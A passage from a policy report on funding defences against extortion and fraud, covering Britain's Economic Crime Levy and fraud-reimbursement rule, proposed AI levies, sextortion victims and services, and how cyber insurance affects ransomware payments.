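The government designed the levy to raise about £100 million a year, and the money helps pay for financial crime investigators and better analysis of banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The fixed bands are simple, but smaller firms in a band pay a larger share of their revenue. A firm with revenue of £36 million pays 0.1% of it, while one just under £1 billion pays less than 0.004%.

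The levy also funds enforcement without rewarding prevention, because a bank that catches every money launderer pays the same as an equally large bank that catches none. The government promised a review by the end of 2027. Until then, there is evidence that a levy can raise money steadily but little that it reduces crime.

### Making banks repay fraud victims

Britain's reimbursement rule gives banks a financial reason to prevent fraud. Since October 2024, they have had to repay most victims whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. A bank may deduct up to £100 from a claim, and can refuse one from a customer who was grossly careless, unless that customer was vulnerable. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The receiving bank previously had little to lose from letting a criminal open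 an account, and now has a reason to check who its customers are.

In the rule's first nine months, victims got back 88% of the money lost in cases it covered, or £112 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. In 2023, under a mainly voluntary system, victims of this type of fraud got back 62%. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the 88% leaves out payments that the rule doesn't cover, but compulsory repayment probably helped.

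The rule's effect on crime is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported 8% fewer cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose by 12% to £257.5 million. The fall in cases is evidence against the fear that guaranteed repayment would make customers much more careless, but the figures don't show how many cases there would have been without the rule.

### Whether either could work for cryptocurrency ransoms

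The reimbursement rule fits extortion less well than the other measure, though neither fits perfectly. The rule covers people who are deceived about whom they are paying or why. A person who pays a blackmailer usually knows both, so the payment probably falls outside the rule.

Extending the rule to extortion could make attacks more profitable. A fraud victim believes the payment is genuine, so a promise of repayment may not change the decision much. An extortion victim weighs the ransom against the loss from refusing. Suppose a criminal demands £50,000 and refusing would cost the victim £10,000. The victim would refuse, but if banks repaid all but £100 of the ransom, paying would be cheaper. More victims would pay, and criminals might demand larger ransoms.

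Cryptocurrency payments also typically have no receiving bank. The victim buys bitcoin through an exchange and sends it to a private wallet, so no company receives the payment. If investigators later trace the money to another exchange, that exchange may be abroad, and the criminal may already have withdrawn the money. A better adaptation would penalise poor checks without repaying ransoms, by requiring an exchange that carelessly cashed out a ransom to pay the same amount into a fund for victims' recovery costs.

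The levy is easier to adapt. Cryptocurrency exchanges that operate in Britain already have to follow the money-laundering rules, so the levy covers the larger ones. The government could charge them more without tracing any payments, and spend the money on decryption tools or help for small victims. An exchange with no British business would still pay nothing.

### Proposals for an AI levy

Several people have proposed similar charges on AI companies, though mostly for other purposes. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the news site Axios that AI companies might pay 3% of their revenue from model use to the government for redistribution, mainly because he expected AI to eliminate jobs. That September, US Senator Mark Kelly's *AI for America* proposed that leading AI companies pay into an "AI Horizon Fund" for worker training and infrastructure.

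Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a scheme closer to the cheapest-preventer principle. The government would cover developers' liability for catastrophes too large for private insurers, and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate those risks under a scoring system designed to reward honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety work that benefits the whole industry. Extortion causes many moderate losses rather than one catastrophe, so regulators could base part of such a fee on past cases of misuse.

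At Amodei's 3%, a levy would raise $300 million a year for every $10 billion of annual AI revenue, more than the $250 million a year that the American state and local grant programme averaged. None of the three proposals reserves money for defence against extortion, so it would have to compete for funding with worker training and other uses.

Many companies would probably pass at least part of the charge on to their customers, as critics object. The price of an AI service would then include some of the cost of the harm it makes possible, which is fairer than leaving all of that cost to people who never used the service. Competition from free models is a harder problem. A 3% charge is unlikely to make many businesses leave a better commercial model for a free one, but a heavy charge might, and a free model would raise no money. Exempting small companies, as the Economic Crime Levy does, would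 protect new developers.

Liability could also slow the release of defensive tools, which is a more serious concern. The same model can find a software flaw for a hospital or for its attacker, so a developer that pays for every misuse has good reason to refuse requests whose purpose is unclear. Anthropic already gives vetted security teams different levels of access. The Hacker News reports that in one test, Anthropic's safeguards blocked 46 of 50 tasks at the basic defensive level but none at the level for authorised attack testing. A small charity without a security specialist may struggle to qualify for the higher level, and heavier liability could make the vetting stricter.

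Lawmakers could limit this effect by holding developers liable only if they fail to meet a set standard, such as a requirement to check the identity of people who request advanced tools and to act on signs of abuse. A levy affects release decisions less because its cost doesn't rise with each misuse.

Both users and companies face moral hazard. Users may postpone updates if they expect the software maker to pay for an attack, so the European directive lets courts reduce compensation for careless users. Companies that have paid a levy may feel entitled to stop taking care. A levy discount for good safeguards would help, provided regulators measured the safeguards by how much abuse they stopped rather than by how many flaws a company reported or how many credits it gave away.

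## Defences against sextortion and who funds them

Many sextortion victims are children, and most can pay only a few hundred dollars. They can't buy protection the way a company buys backups, so they depend on social media companies, charities, helplines and police, and on whoever funds those services.

### The victims

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, collects reports of child sexual exploitation from technology companies and the public. NCMEC (2026) counted more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. It had received over 40,000 more by August 2026, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026).

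The REPORT Act probably explains part of the rise from 2024 to 2025. Since May 2024 it has required American companies to report online enticement, which includes sextortion. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* (2025) gives 13,842 reports of financial sextortion for the first half of 2024, which leaves about 22,000 for the second half. There were 23,593 in the first half of 2025 and roughly 26,000 in the second. The largest jump came just as the duty to report began. That duty already applied throughout 2025, so it is a weaker explanation for the further rise in 2026.

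Most victims of financial sextortion are boys. In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a service run by the children's helpline Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse. The IWF acted on 1,175 reports in 2025, and 394 of them mentioned sextortion, according to its *Analysis of Report Remove*. Boys made 98% of the sextortion reports, and most were aged 14 to 17. Sextortion reports in 2026 have already passed the 2025 total, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

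Thorn (2025), an American child-safety non-profit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and found that one in five of the teenagers had experienced sextortion. Offenders most often wanted money from boys, while girls and LGBTQ+ young people were the most likely to face demands for more sexual images. A third of victims knew the offender offline, and defences aimed at foreign gangs won't do much to protect them from a classmate or a former boyfriend.

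Adults are victims too. The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion complaints in 2025 and referred just over 5,700 of them to NCMEC (CyberScoop, 2026), which suggests that most of the others came from adults. The Knysna-Plett Herald's *Sextortion scams surge worldwide as teenage boys remain primary targets* (2026) puts the losses reported to the FBI at more than $44 million, or about $590 per complaint. That average includes people who paid nothing and probably a few who paid a lot, so a typical payment could be quite different.

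The harm can go far beyond the money lost. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have killed themselves after financial sextortion since 2021. Thorn's *New data reveals the devastating toll of sextortion on kids* reports that 15% of victims surveyed had harmed themselves in response, and 18% had sent more sexual images because of the threats.

### Fabricated images and small demands

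Offenders who fabricate intimate images do not need to win a victim's trust, so they can threaten anyone whose photograph is online, not just the few people who would send an intimate picture.

Suppose an offender contacts 1,000 boys, 2% of them send an image, and a quarter of those pay $300. Five boys pay, and the offender takes $1,500. If the offender fabricates an image of every boy and 1% pay $300, ten boys pay and the offender takes $3,000. The crime has become more profitable even though the share of threatened boys who pay has fallen from 25% to 1%. Victims may find it easier to dismiss fakes, particularly as people get used to seeing them, but a 15-year-old may not expect his classmates to believe him when he says an image is fake.

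In 2025, 397 reports to Britain's Report Remove service, or 21% of the total, included imagery that the child believed was fake. There were 420 such reports in the first six months of 2026, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). These figures cover all reports to the service, not only sextortion, so the share of sextortion that relies on fakes could be higher or lower.

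Victims of small demands also lack the professional help available to companies. A firm facing a $100,000 ransom can call an insurer, a lawyer and a team of specialists. Nobody sells that kind of help to a teenager facing a $300 demand, because an hour of a specialist's time may cost as much as the ransom.

Police investigators each have to cover many victims. In June 2026, the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation (TBI, 2026) had four agents trying to identify and locate more than 150 child victims of sextortion, about 38 per agent.

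### Matching images by their fingerprints

The main technical defence is hash matching, which recognises copies of a known image by a short numerical fingerprint, or hash. NCMEC's Take It Down service is for people whose images date from before they turned 18. The victim selects the image on their own phone or computer, which calculates the hash and sends only that to NCMEC. NCMEC passes the hash to participating platforms, which can block matching uploads. StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, does the same for adults. With Report Remove, the child sends in the image itself, and an IWF analyst checks that it is illegal before sharing its hash.

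A victim can use these services before the offender has posted anything, which weakens the threat to publish. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records more than 130,000 submissions to Take It Down in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos. These numbers measure demand for the service, but not how many uploads it blocked or how many victims felt safe enough to refuse payment.

Hash matching fails when the platform can't see what people send in private messages, as with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. This matters a great deal for sextortion because offenders usually threaten to send the picture to the victim's friends and family, which they can do without posting it publicly.

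Sites that don't take part are another gap. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to NCMEC, but by the end of 2025 only 78 had chosen to use its main list of hashes of child sexual abuse images, which is separate from the Take It Down list. These counts make the gap look larger than it is, since five companies sent over 75% of the industry's reports. But publication is what Varian calls a weakest-link problem, because an offender needs only one site that doesn't check. Spending on better matching at the largest platforms doesn't prevent images from being posted on that site.

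Hash matching can also miss altered images. The simplest kind of hash changes completely when a single pixel changes. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate resizing and small edits, but not every change. IWF analysts regularly see grids in which the offender has combined a boy's intimate picture with his face, his contact list and text accusing him of being a paedophile. A hash of the original picture may not match the grid. If an offender can generate new fakes in seconds, each one needs its own hash, which the victim can't supply without first receiving a copy.

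Removal after publication is often too slow. In 2025 NCMEC sent platforms more than 172,000 notices about images and other material, and platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove images and videos. Jordan DeMay, the Michigan teenager blackmailed in 2022, died within hours of the first message.

### Limits on contact and suspicious accounts

Platforms can act earlier by making it harder for strangers to reach teenagers. Since September 2024, Instagram has put teenagers into accounts that accept messages only from people they follow or are already connected to. Offenders can therefore reach fewer teenagers, which lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. The protection fails if a teenager has given a false age or accepts a follow request from an attractive stranger. Offenders can also use hacked accounts, as DeMay's blackmailers did, and these may look familiar to the teenager.

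The best available evidence that such limits matter comes from TikTok, which loosened one in 2025 by letting users exchange images in direct messages. Reports of financial sextortion on TikTok then "skyrocketed", according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel, which cites data from Cybertip.ca, a Canadian reporting hotline. Overall growth in sextortion could explain some of the increase, and offenders may have moved to TikTok from other platforms. TikTok replied that it reminds users to share images only with people they trust, and that its lack of end-to-end encryption makes it less attractive to offenders.

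At least seven countries, including Australia, have adopted nationwide restrictions to keep children off social media, and another 15 jurisdictions have committed to similar rules or are considering them, according to Associated Press' *As teen sextortion surges* (2026). A minimum age could remove many targets from the platforms where offenders look for them, but it does not protect adults, or children who get around it.

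Platforms can also look for offenders without reading whole conversations, for example by flagging an account that sends the same opening line to hundreds of teenage boys. In July 2024 Meta announced that it had removed about 63,000 Nigerian accounts for attempting financial sextortion. Removing an account costs the offender only the price of a new one. Reports to NCMEC did not fall afterwards, though the new reporting duty could have hidden a decline in sextortion.

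A platform could test whether its limits work by introducing them for a random half of its teenage users and comparing how many in each half later report threats. The test would cost little, since the company already holds the data.

### Helplines and police

Sextortionists rely on panic. A helpline can slow the victim down, explain that paying usually brings further demands, help get images removed and stay in contact with someone at risk of suicide. This lowers the payment rate, and it works even when the image is fake or the messages are encrypted. Most of the Australian ransomware victims asked someone they knew for advice, but a boy who is ashamed of a picture may not tell anyone.

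More children are now asking for help. NCMEC received over 5,700 reports directly from victims of all kinds of exploitation in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024. Among public reports of sextortion where NCMEC knew who the reporter was, 94% came from the child or a parent. Most sextortion reports still come from companies, so many of the children have probably never spoken to a counsellor. No controlled comparison yet shows that helpline callers pay blackmailers less often, but the advice is cheap and unlikely to do harm.

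Police can remove a whole group of offenders at once, while a platform can only delete their accounts. But police first need to connect many small cases, and offenders make this harder by quickly moving victims to encrypted apps. Companies' reports also often lack detail. In 2025, more than 10% contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened, so it couldn't pass them to a local force. Many suspects are in other countries, which slows arrests further.

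### Where the money comes from

NCMEC relies heavily on US Justice Department funding. A 2013 law, later extended to 2023, authorised up to $32.2 million a year for NCMEC's core work. Spread across the 21.3 million reports it received in 2025, that would be about $1.50 each, and the money also has to pay for the search for missing children. NCMEC also takes private donations. Meta provided the initial funding for Take It Down. The 2025 CyberTipline report credits the Justice Department and Meta with supporting the software that sends reports to police, but gives no amounts.

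British services rely on a similar mixture:

| Service | Main sources of money |
|---|---|
| IWF | Annual fees from member companies, from about £1,000 to tens of thousands of pounds depending on size |
| StopNCII | SWGfL, with support from Meta and other technology companies |
| Revenge Porn Helpline (for adults) | Home Office grants to SWGfL |
| Childline | The children's charity NSPCC, mostly from public donations |

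The IWF's fees resemble a levy in that larger companies pay more, but membership is voluntary. A website that doesn't join saves the fee, while the harm from the images it hosts falls on others.

Helping victims would cost large platforms little relative to their revenue. If each of the 50,000 reports in 2025 led to an hour with a counsellor at $50 an hour, the total would be $2.5 million, less than 0.002% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The true cost would be several times higher, because a helpline needs staff on duty day and night whether or not anyone calls, but any large platform could still easily afford it.

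### Relying on the companies' money

Charities that take money from platforms might hesitate to criticise them. A platform can also stop giving at any time, and it can choose to pay for popular tools rather than changes to its own product that would drive users away.

There is little sign that the money has kept NCMEC quiet. Lauren Coffren, one of its executive directors, told the Associated Press that the whole system "is completely broken". NCMEC publishes the names of companies whose reports regularly lack useful information. The 2025 list included Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI, and NCMEC says all three improved significantly in early 2026. This is modest evidence that publicity changes how companies behave.

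The dependence may also subtly affect which defences exist. Hash lists and reporting software fit easily into a platform's existing business, but stricter limits on messages from strangers, or a delay before two new contacts can exchange images, might reduce use of the product. A charity can't impose these measures, just as NCMEC can't make companies use its hash list.

Counting reports can also make a company look diligent when its reports don't help any child who is facing a threat. Amazon AI Services sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 about suspected abuse images in the data it used to train AI models. None contained information that could help investigators find an offender or a victim.

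### What American law requires

American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material, including sextortion, once they know about it, but they have no duty to look for it. A company can therefore reduce its reports without making anyone safer. NCMEC says the spread of end-to-end encryption contributed to a 19% drop in reports of child sexual abuse material in 2024. Meta, which finished making encryption the default on Facebook Messenger that year, still filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, far more than any other social media company.

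The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of adults or children without consent, including realistic fakes, or to threaten to do so. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

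NCMEC's average of 2.6 days is about 62 hours, so a platform that meets the deadline would be somewhat faster. But the duty begins only after publication and a request, so it does little for a victim who has an hour to pay. In testimony to a Senate committee, Coffren (2025) credited Congress with "decisive action" through this law and the REPORT Act, but said each addresses a discrete kind of crime.

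### What British law requires

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content before any harm occurs. They can follow codes from the regulator, Ofcom, or use other effective means. Under the codes, services where grooming is a serious risk should by default prevent strangers from sending children direct messages. File-sharing services of any size have to use hash matching to detect known child abuse images, according to IWF's *Online Safety Act*.

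Ofcom widened these expectations in 2026. In May it decided to recommend that certain services also use hash matching for adults' intimate images, including explicit deepfakes (Ofcom, *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images*, 2026). It later extended matching for child abuse images to more sites, including pornography services (IWF, *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*). These rules address sites that won't join voluntarily, but they largely exclude private messages because Ofcom can't use its codes to recommend that companies scan the content of private communications.

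Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but it has also got results without a fine. During its work on file-sharing services, it found that two sites under investigation were sending users to another site, Pixeldrain. Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services* reports that Pixeldrain's provider then reassessed its risks and introduced perceptual hash matching. This small example of displacement shows why a regulator has to follow users to the next site.

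Platforms pay for this supervision. From the 2026/27 financial year, Ofcom charges companies with relevant worldwide revenue of at least £250 million, unless less than £10 million of it comes from Britain. Ofcom had estimated that the fee would be 0.02% to 0.03% of relevant revenue, or £2 million to £3 million a year for a company with £10 billion.

The fee solves the free-rider problem for the regulator, since a company can't avoid it by declining to join. But it pays for Ofcom's work, not for Childline, StopNCII or the IWF, and fines go to the Treasury. Parliament could add a small compulsory charge for victim services to the fee. This would replace donations that platforms can withdraw, and the charities would no longer need to ask the companies for money.

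Ofcom plans to publish a report next summer on what the industry has done to reduce online harms to women and girls. It will be more useful if it counts victims and threats as well as the measures companies have adopted. Most victims of financial sextortion are boys, so they may need a separate count.

### Privacy and wrongful removal

Encryption protects victims as well as offenders, because it keeps hackers, abusive partners and governments out of private conversations, including those with intimate pictures. Meta argues that it can protect teenagers without reading their messages, by watching for suspicious patterns of contact, blocking suspect accounts from finding teenagers and making it easier to report abuse. A former Meta employee told the Associated Press that the company knew default encryption would affect child safety but decided it could reduce the risk. The fall in reports is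 a reason to doubt that these measures find as much abuse as reading messages does, though it doesn't prove that more children came to harm.

Detecting nudity on the phone itself may avoid the conflict, because the phone checks a picture before the app encrypts it, then warns the child or blocks the picture if it is nude. The IWF supports this approach. On-device detection could stop a boy from sending a real image, but it can't stop a blackmailer from making a fake one.

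Critics worry that once phones check pictures for one purpose, governments will demand checks for others. In 2022, Apple dropped a plan to compare users' photos with a list of known abuse images after such objections. That plan could have led to reports about users. A warning that stays on the phone and alerts nobody else is much less intrusive, but a compulsory block on adults' phones would be harder to justify.

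Wrongful removal is a greater danger with Take It Down and StopNCII than with NCMEC's main list. NCMEC staff review an image at least three times before adding it to that list. The other two services never receive the image, so they can't check it, and someone could submit the hash of a lawful photograph to suppress it. Platforms can limit the damage by looking at a matching file before deleting it.

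Free-speech groups worry more about the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A platform has 48 hours to decide, risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, and has legal protection if it removes one in good faith. It doesn't have to let the person who posted the image appeal. Many platforms will therefore remove lawful material, such as news photographs or consensual adult content, when someone complains. Supporters reply that a request must be signed, identify the image and state that it was published without consent. They also point out that exposure, unlike the removal of a photograph, can't be undone. That is a good reason to remove an image first, but not to deny an appeal afterwards.

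### When individual victims pay

Each payment helps fund threats against other people, so the theoretical case for banning ransom payments applies to individuals too. Yet there is little support for criminalising payments by sextortion victims, and Britain's planned ban excludes private citizens.

A ban on payments would probably make the crime worse for many victims. The offender could take a first payment and then threaten to report the victim for making it. Some of the grids that boys send to the IWF already accuse them of serious crimes, and a ban would let offenders truthfully accuse a boy who had paid of breaking the law. Victims would also have a reason to avoid the police, who need their reports to connect cases. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Sextortion and Teen Suicide* argues instead for a system in which young people can disclose threats without fear of legal consequences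 or punishment at school.

A ban on payments is also less necessary for sextortion than for ransomware. A company that pays a ransom may get its files back, so its own interest can conflict with everyone else's. NCMEC warns that paying a sextortionist rarely stops the blackmail. If so, refusing is usually better for both the victim and the next target. Good advice can then achieve much of what a ban is meant to achieve, although it is hard to get that advice to a frightened person in time.

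Payment companies could help without punishing anyone. The Associated Press found that sextortionists move money through gift cards and through PayPal accounts that other people hold for them. PayPal says it invests heavily in disrupting suspicious activity, and it deleted three such accounts that the reporters identified. Payment companies could briefly delay a teenager's first large payment to a stranger and show a helpline number on the screen, which would give a victim time to talk to someone.

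## What cyber insurance pays for and what it changes

Cyber insurance spreads the cost of attacks among the organisations that buy it. Each pays a premium, usually every year, and the insurer compensates those that are attacked. Policyholders can also call specialists to take over the response, which most sextortion victims can't do. Insurers help pay ransoms and can refuse to cover careless customers, so they may affect both how much attackers earn and how often attacks succeed.

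### What a policy covers and who directs the response

According to Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026), a typical policy covers emergency response, restoring systems, income lost while they are down, legal and public relations costs, damages owed to others, and ransoms. Munich Re is a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers.

The policyholder pays the first part of a loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Ransoms often have a lower limit, called a sub-limit. If the sub-limit is $100,000, a victim that pays a $150,000 ransom must cover at least $50,000 itself.

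Insurers set prices using questionnaires, scans of the customer's internet-facing systems and data on past claims. Cyber insurers spent 42 cents of each premium dollar on claims in 2023, according to a figure in Ramjee and Leverett (2025), *From ransoms to ruin*. The rest covers running costs, reinsurance, reserves for bad years and profit. At that ratio, a firm with a 1% chance each year of losing $100,000 would pay about $2,400 a year to insure against an expected loss of $1,000.

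*Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a study for the think tank RUSI, draws on interviews and a workshop to describe what happens after an attack. The victim usually calls a hotline run by a law firm or claims handler, which recommends investigators and negotiators from the insurer's approved panel. Lawyers normally coordinate the work, partly because legal privilege can keep the findings out of later lawsuits.

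The insurer chooses the panel but usually stays out of the meetings where the victim decides whether to pay. It has more say over reimbursement. Many policies require the insurer's written consent to a ransom payment, and others require the payment to be necessary, reasonable and legal. Insurers told MacColl and colleagues that they approve payments only as a last resort, but policies rarely define "last resort". One American broker had never seen an insurer overrule a victim who decided to pay. The main exception is when the money might go to someone under government sanctions.

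### The market and the protection gap

Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* puts worldwide premiums at $16.4 billion in 2026, about two-thirds of them in North America. Large companies are far more likely to have cover than small ones:

| Size of business | Share with cyber insurance | Premiums in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | 5–10% | $4.9 billion, including small and medium |
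| Small and medium | 10–20% | Included above |
| Mid-market | 40–50% | $4.1 billion |
| Large | 60–70% | $7.4 billion |

These take-up rates look low beside the British government's survey, in which just under half of businesses report some cyber cover, but many of those firms rely on a clause in a general policy. In the 2023 survey, only 7% of businesses had a dedicated cyber policy.

Cyber insurance prices have fallen for four years in a row, by about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* also reports early signs that the decline is slowing. Insurers disagree about how fast the market will grow. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) estimates premiums of nearly $15 billion in 2025 and forecasts about $28 billion by 2030, or growth of about 13% a year. Swiss Re reports growth of only 5% a year since 2022. At that rate, the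 market would reach about $20 billion in 2030.

The protection gap is the share of losses that insurance doesn't cover. If 15% of small firms had cover and their policies paid 80% of their losses, insurance would pay for 12% of all small-firm losses, leaving a gap of 88%. The gap for natural disasters in 2025 was 52%, according to Munich Re. Nobody has a reliable figure for cyberattacks, because many victims never report what they lost.

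Large companies also have a gap in their insurance cover. Swiss Re estimates that they buy an average of about $120 million of cover in the United States and $90 million in Europe. Over the past five years, about ten losses a year have exceeded $120 million.

### Whether insurance raises ransoms

Insurance lets victims afford larger ransoms. A firm with $50,000 in the bank and a $1 million policy can pay far more than it could without the policy. Attackers know this, and according to MacColl and colleagues, a leaked 2021 training manual from the Conti ransomware group told affiliates to search victims' files for words such as "policy", "insurance" and "underwriting".

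There is less evidence that attackers choose victims because they are insured. Criminals who sell access to hacked networks usually advertise the victim's country, revenue and industry, but rarely its insurance.

*Ransomware Economics*, a 2023 study by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, provides the best measurements of ransoms paid with and without insurance. It covers 481 ransomware attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2022, recorded by the Dutch police or an incident-response company. Insured victims who paid gave the attackers €708,105 on average, compared with €133,016 for uninsured victims who paid. In the 382 cases with complete records, insured victims' ransoms were still about 2.8 times as large after adjustment for revenue, backups, data theft and other differences.

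Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, returned to the 481 incidents and divided each negotiation into stages. They found that insured victims received smaller discounts, and their estimate implies a discount about 22% smaller than an uninsured victim would get on the same opening demand. If an uninsured victim got €40,000 off a €100,000 demand, an insured victim would get about €31,000 off and pay 15% more.

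A 15% difference accounts for only a small part of a 2.8-fold gap, so most of the gap must come from higher opening demands or from the kind of organisation that buys insurance.

The second possibility is a selection effect. Organisations that depend heavily on their computers are probably more likely to buy insurance, and might pay larger ransoms even without it. Comparing victims with and without backups can mislead in the same way. Among the Dutch victims who paid, those with fully recoverable backups paid about €1.5 million on average, while those with no backups paid about €51,000. This is because organisations with more valuable data are more likely to keep backups, not because backups make ransoms thirty times larger.

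The researchers adjusted for revenue but had no measure of how much each victim depended on its systems. Only 33 insured victims in the data paid, so a few large ransoms could also skew the average. Insurance probably raises ransoms, but by less than the factor of 2.8 suggests. An insurer could test this by comparing ransoms before and after it cut the sub-limit for a random group of customers.

The 2025 study also covers 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 ransomware groups, but the researchers did not use them to test the effect of insurance. No victim got a ransom discount or paid in chats of ten messages or fewer. In chats of more than 100 messages, the median discount was about 66%, and 45% of victims paid. Victims who intend to pay have more reason to keep talking, so longer chats may not cause the payments.

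### Whether insured victims pay more often

Critics have long accused insurers of encouraging victims to pay because a ransom can cost less than a long shutdown. They often cite Lake City, Florida, which paid a ransom of about $460,000 in 2019, with insurance covering all but a $10,000 deductible. A city spokesperson said the insurer had made the decision. But someone directly involved told MacColl and colleagues that the insurer was not in the meetings and that the advice came from an outside lawyer.

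MacColl and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that insured victims are much more likely to pay. Almost all their interviewees said that insurers don't tell victims whether to pay, but many of them worked for insurers or for companies that insurers hire, so they had an interest in saying so. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) found that opinion was divided, and concluded that the effect depends on how badly the attack disrupts the business and whether the attacker has stolen sensitive data.

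In the Dutch data, 44% of insured victims paid, compared with 24% of uninsured ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors, and the 2025 analysis also found no significant effect.

One explanation is that insurance reduces the cost of refusing as well as the cost of paying. Suppose the ransom is €100,000 and refusing would cost €60,000 in lost business. An uninsured victim would refuse. So would a victim whose policy covered 90% of both costs, because paying would cost it €10,000 and refusing €6,000. But if the policy covered 90% of the ransom and only half of the lost business, refusing would cost €30,000 and the victim would pay. How much a policy covers of each cost may matter more than whether the victim is insured.

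The adjusted results could also hide an indirect effect of insurance, which often leads victims to hire a response firm. In the 2023 study, 52% of victims in the response company's records paid, compared with 21% of those known only to the police. Adjusting for the firm's involvement removed any effect that insurance has through it. However, the firm's clients may have paid more often because victims in the worst trouble are the most likely to call a specialist.

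Specialists can also help victims avoid paying. A director of a recovery firm told MacColl and colleagues that delaying the decision by even a few days makes payment less likely, and cover for lost income makes it easier to wait. At Coveware, a response firm, the share of clients who paid fell from 76% in 2019 to 41% in 2022, though better backups and police action may explain part of the fall. The evidence rules out the simple claim that insurers make victims pay, but the samples are too small to rule out that insurance moderately increases the payment rate.

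### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Until about 2020, insurers competed so hard for customers that they asked for little security. One underwriter told MacColl and colleagues that an applicant could answer no to every security question and still get cover. By 2021, heavy ransomware losses had led nearly all insurers to require multi-factor authentication and off-site backups before they would cover ransomware, with exceptions for micro businesses and some small firms.

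Some insurers enforce their conditions. One refused to cover applicants with an exposed remote-access service until they closed it. In 2022 Travelers asked an American court to cancel a policy because the customer had misdescribed its use of multi-factor authentication. Chubb makes customers bear more of a loss if they leave a known software flaw unpatched for too long.

Little public evidence shows which of these conditions reduce claims, because insurers keep their data private and lawyers often discourage written reports that someone could use in court. A 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' security questionnaires with their later incidents. Organisations that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were almost six times less likely to have an incident, while those with broad multi-factor authentication were only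 1.4 times less likely. Careful organisations tend to take many precautions at once, so neither figure isolates the effect of a single measure.

Of the victims in the Dutch data whose backups worked fully, 11% paid the ransom, compared with 28% of those who could recover only part of their data and 27% of those with no backups. Insurers should therefore ask customers when they last restored their systems from backups, as well as whether they have them. Meurs and colleagues also cite an industry study in which off-site backups, the kind insurers usually demand, failed more often than other kinds.

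*Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place* found that insurers' strict conditions had raised security standards but might prevent some organisations from buying worthwhile insurance. A firm below the security poverty line could go without both the compensation and the expert help that insurance provides.

Falling prices create the opposite danger, that insurers will relax their security requirements. In July 2026 S&P Global reported that insurers were offering more cover for less money. An insurer that insists on tested backups may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, which is how standards slipped before 2020.

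### How kidnap insurers hold ransoms down

Kidnap insurance has existed since the 1930s, and the economist Anja Shortland has studied how insurers keep ransoms under control. They keep policies secret so kidnappers don't know how much money is available. They reimburse a ransom only after it is paid, so the family or employer must first raise the cash. An experienced negotiator increases the offer slowly, in shrinking steps, perhaps from $50,000 to $70,000 and then to $78,000, to convince the kidnappers that little money is left.

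Shortland calls the result "ransom discipline". An insurer that settles quickly for a large sum saves its customer some distress but raises the ransom for the next kidnapping, which a competitor may have to pay. Ransomware payments harm later victims through the same externality. Kidnap insurers limit it because they are a small group, centred on the Lloyd's of London insurance market, and can agree on how to negotiate and can pressure members who overpay.

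RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* (2023), which Shortland wrote with Tom Keatinge and Jamie MacColl, compares this system with cyber insurance. It found that cyber insurers did not agree on good negotiating practice and had failed to build institutions that put the common good ahead of each company's interest. Specialists from both fields agreed that cyber insurers couldn't simply copy the kidnap protocols.

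Several features of ransomware make discipline harder:

- An attacker inside the network may find the insurance policy and read the limit.
- A closed factory loses money every day, so its owner may not be able to afford weeks of slow bargaining.
- A kidnapper who releases a hostage has nothing left to sell, but a data thief can keep a copy.
- Cyber insurers deal with far more cases and compete for customers in a younger market.

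The negotiators can also have poor incentives. MacColl and colleagues heard of at least one firm that took a percentage of every ransom it helped to pay.

Insurers could still adopt parts of the kidnap model by sharing records of what each gang accepted, paying negotiators fixed fees and dropping firms that settle too quickly. In 2024 British insurance associations and the NCSC published joint guidance for organisations considering paying a ransom, but it is voluntary and doesn't stop insurers from competing on how quickly they approve ransoms.

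### When many customers are attacked at once

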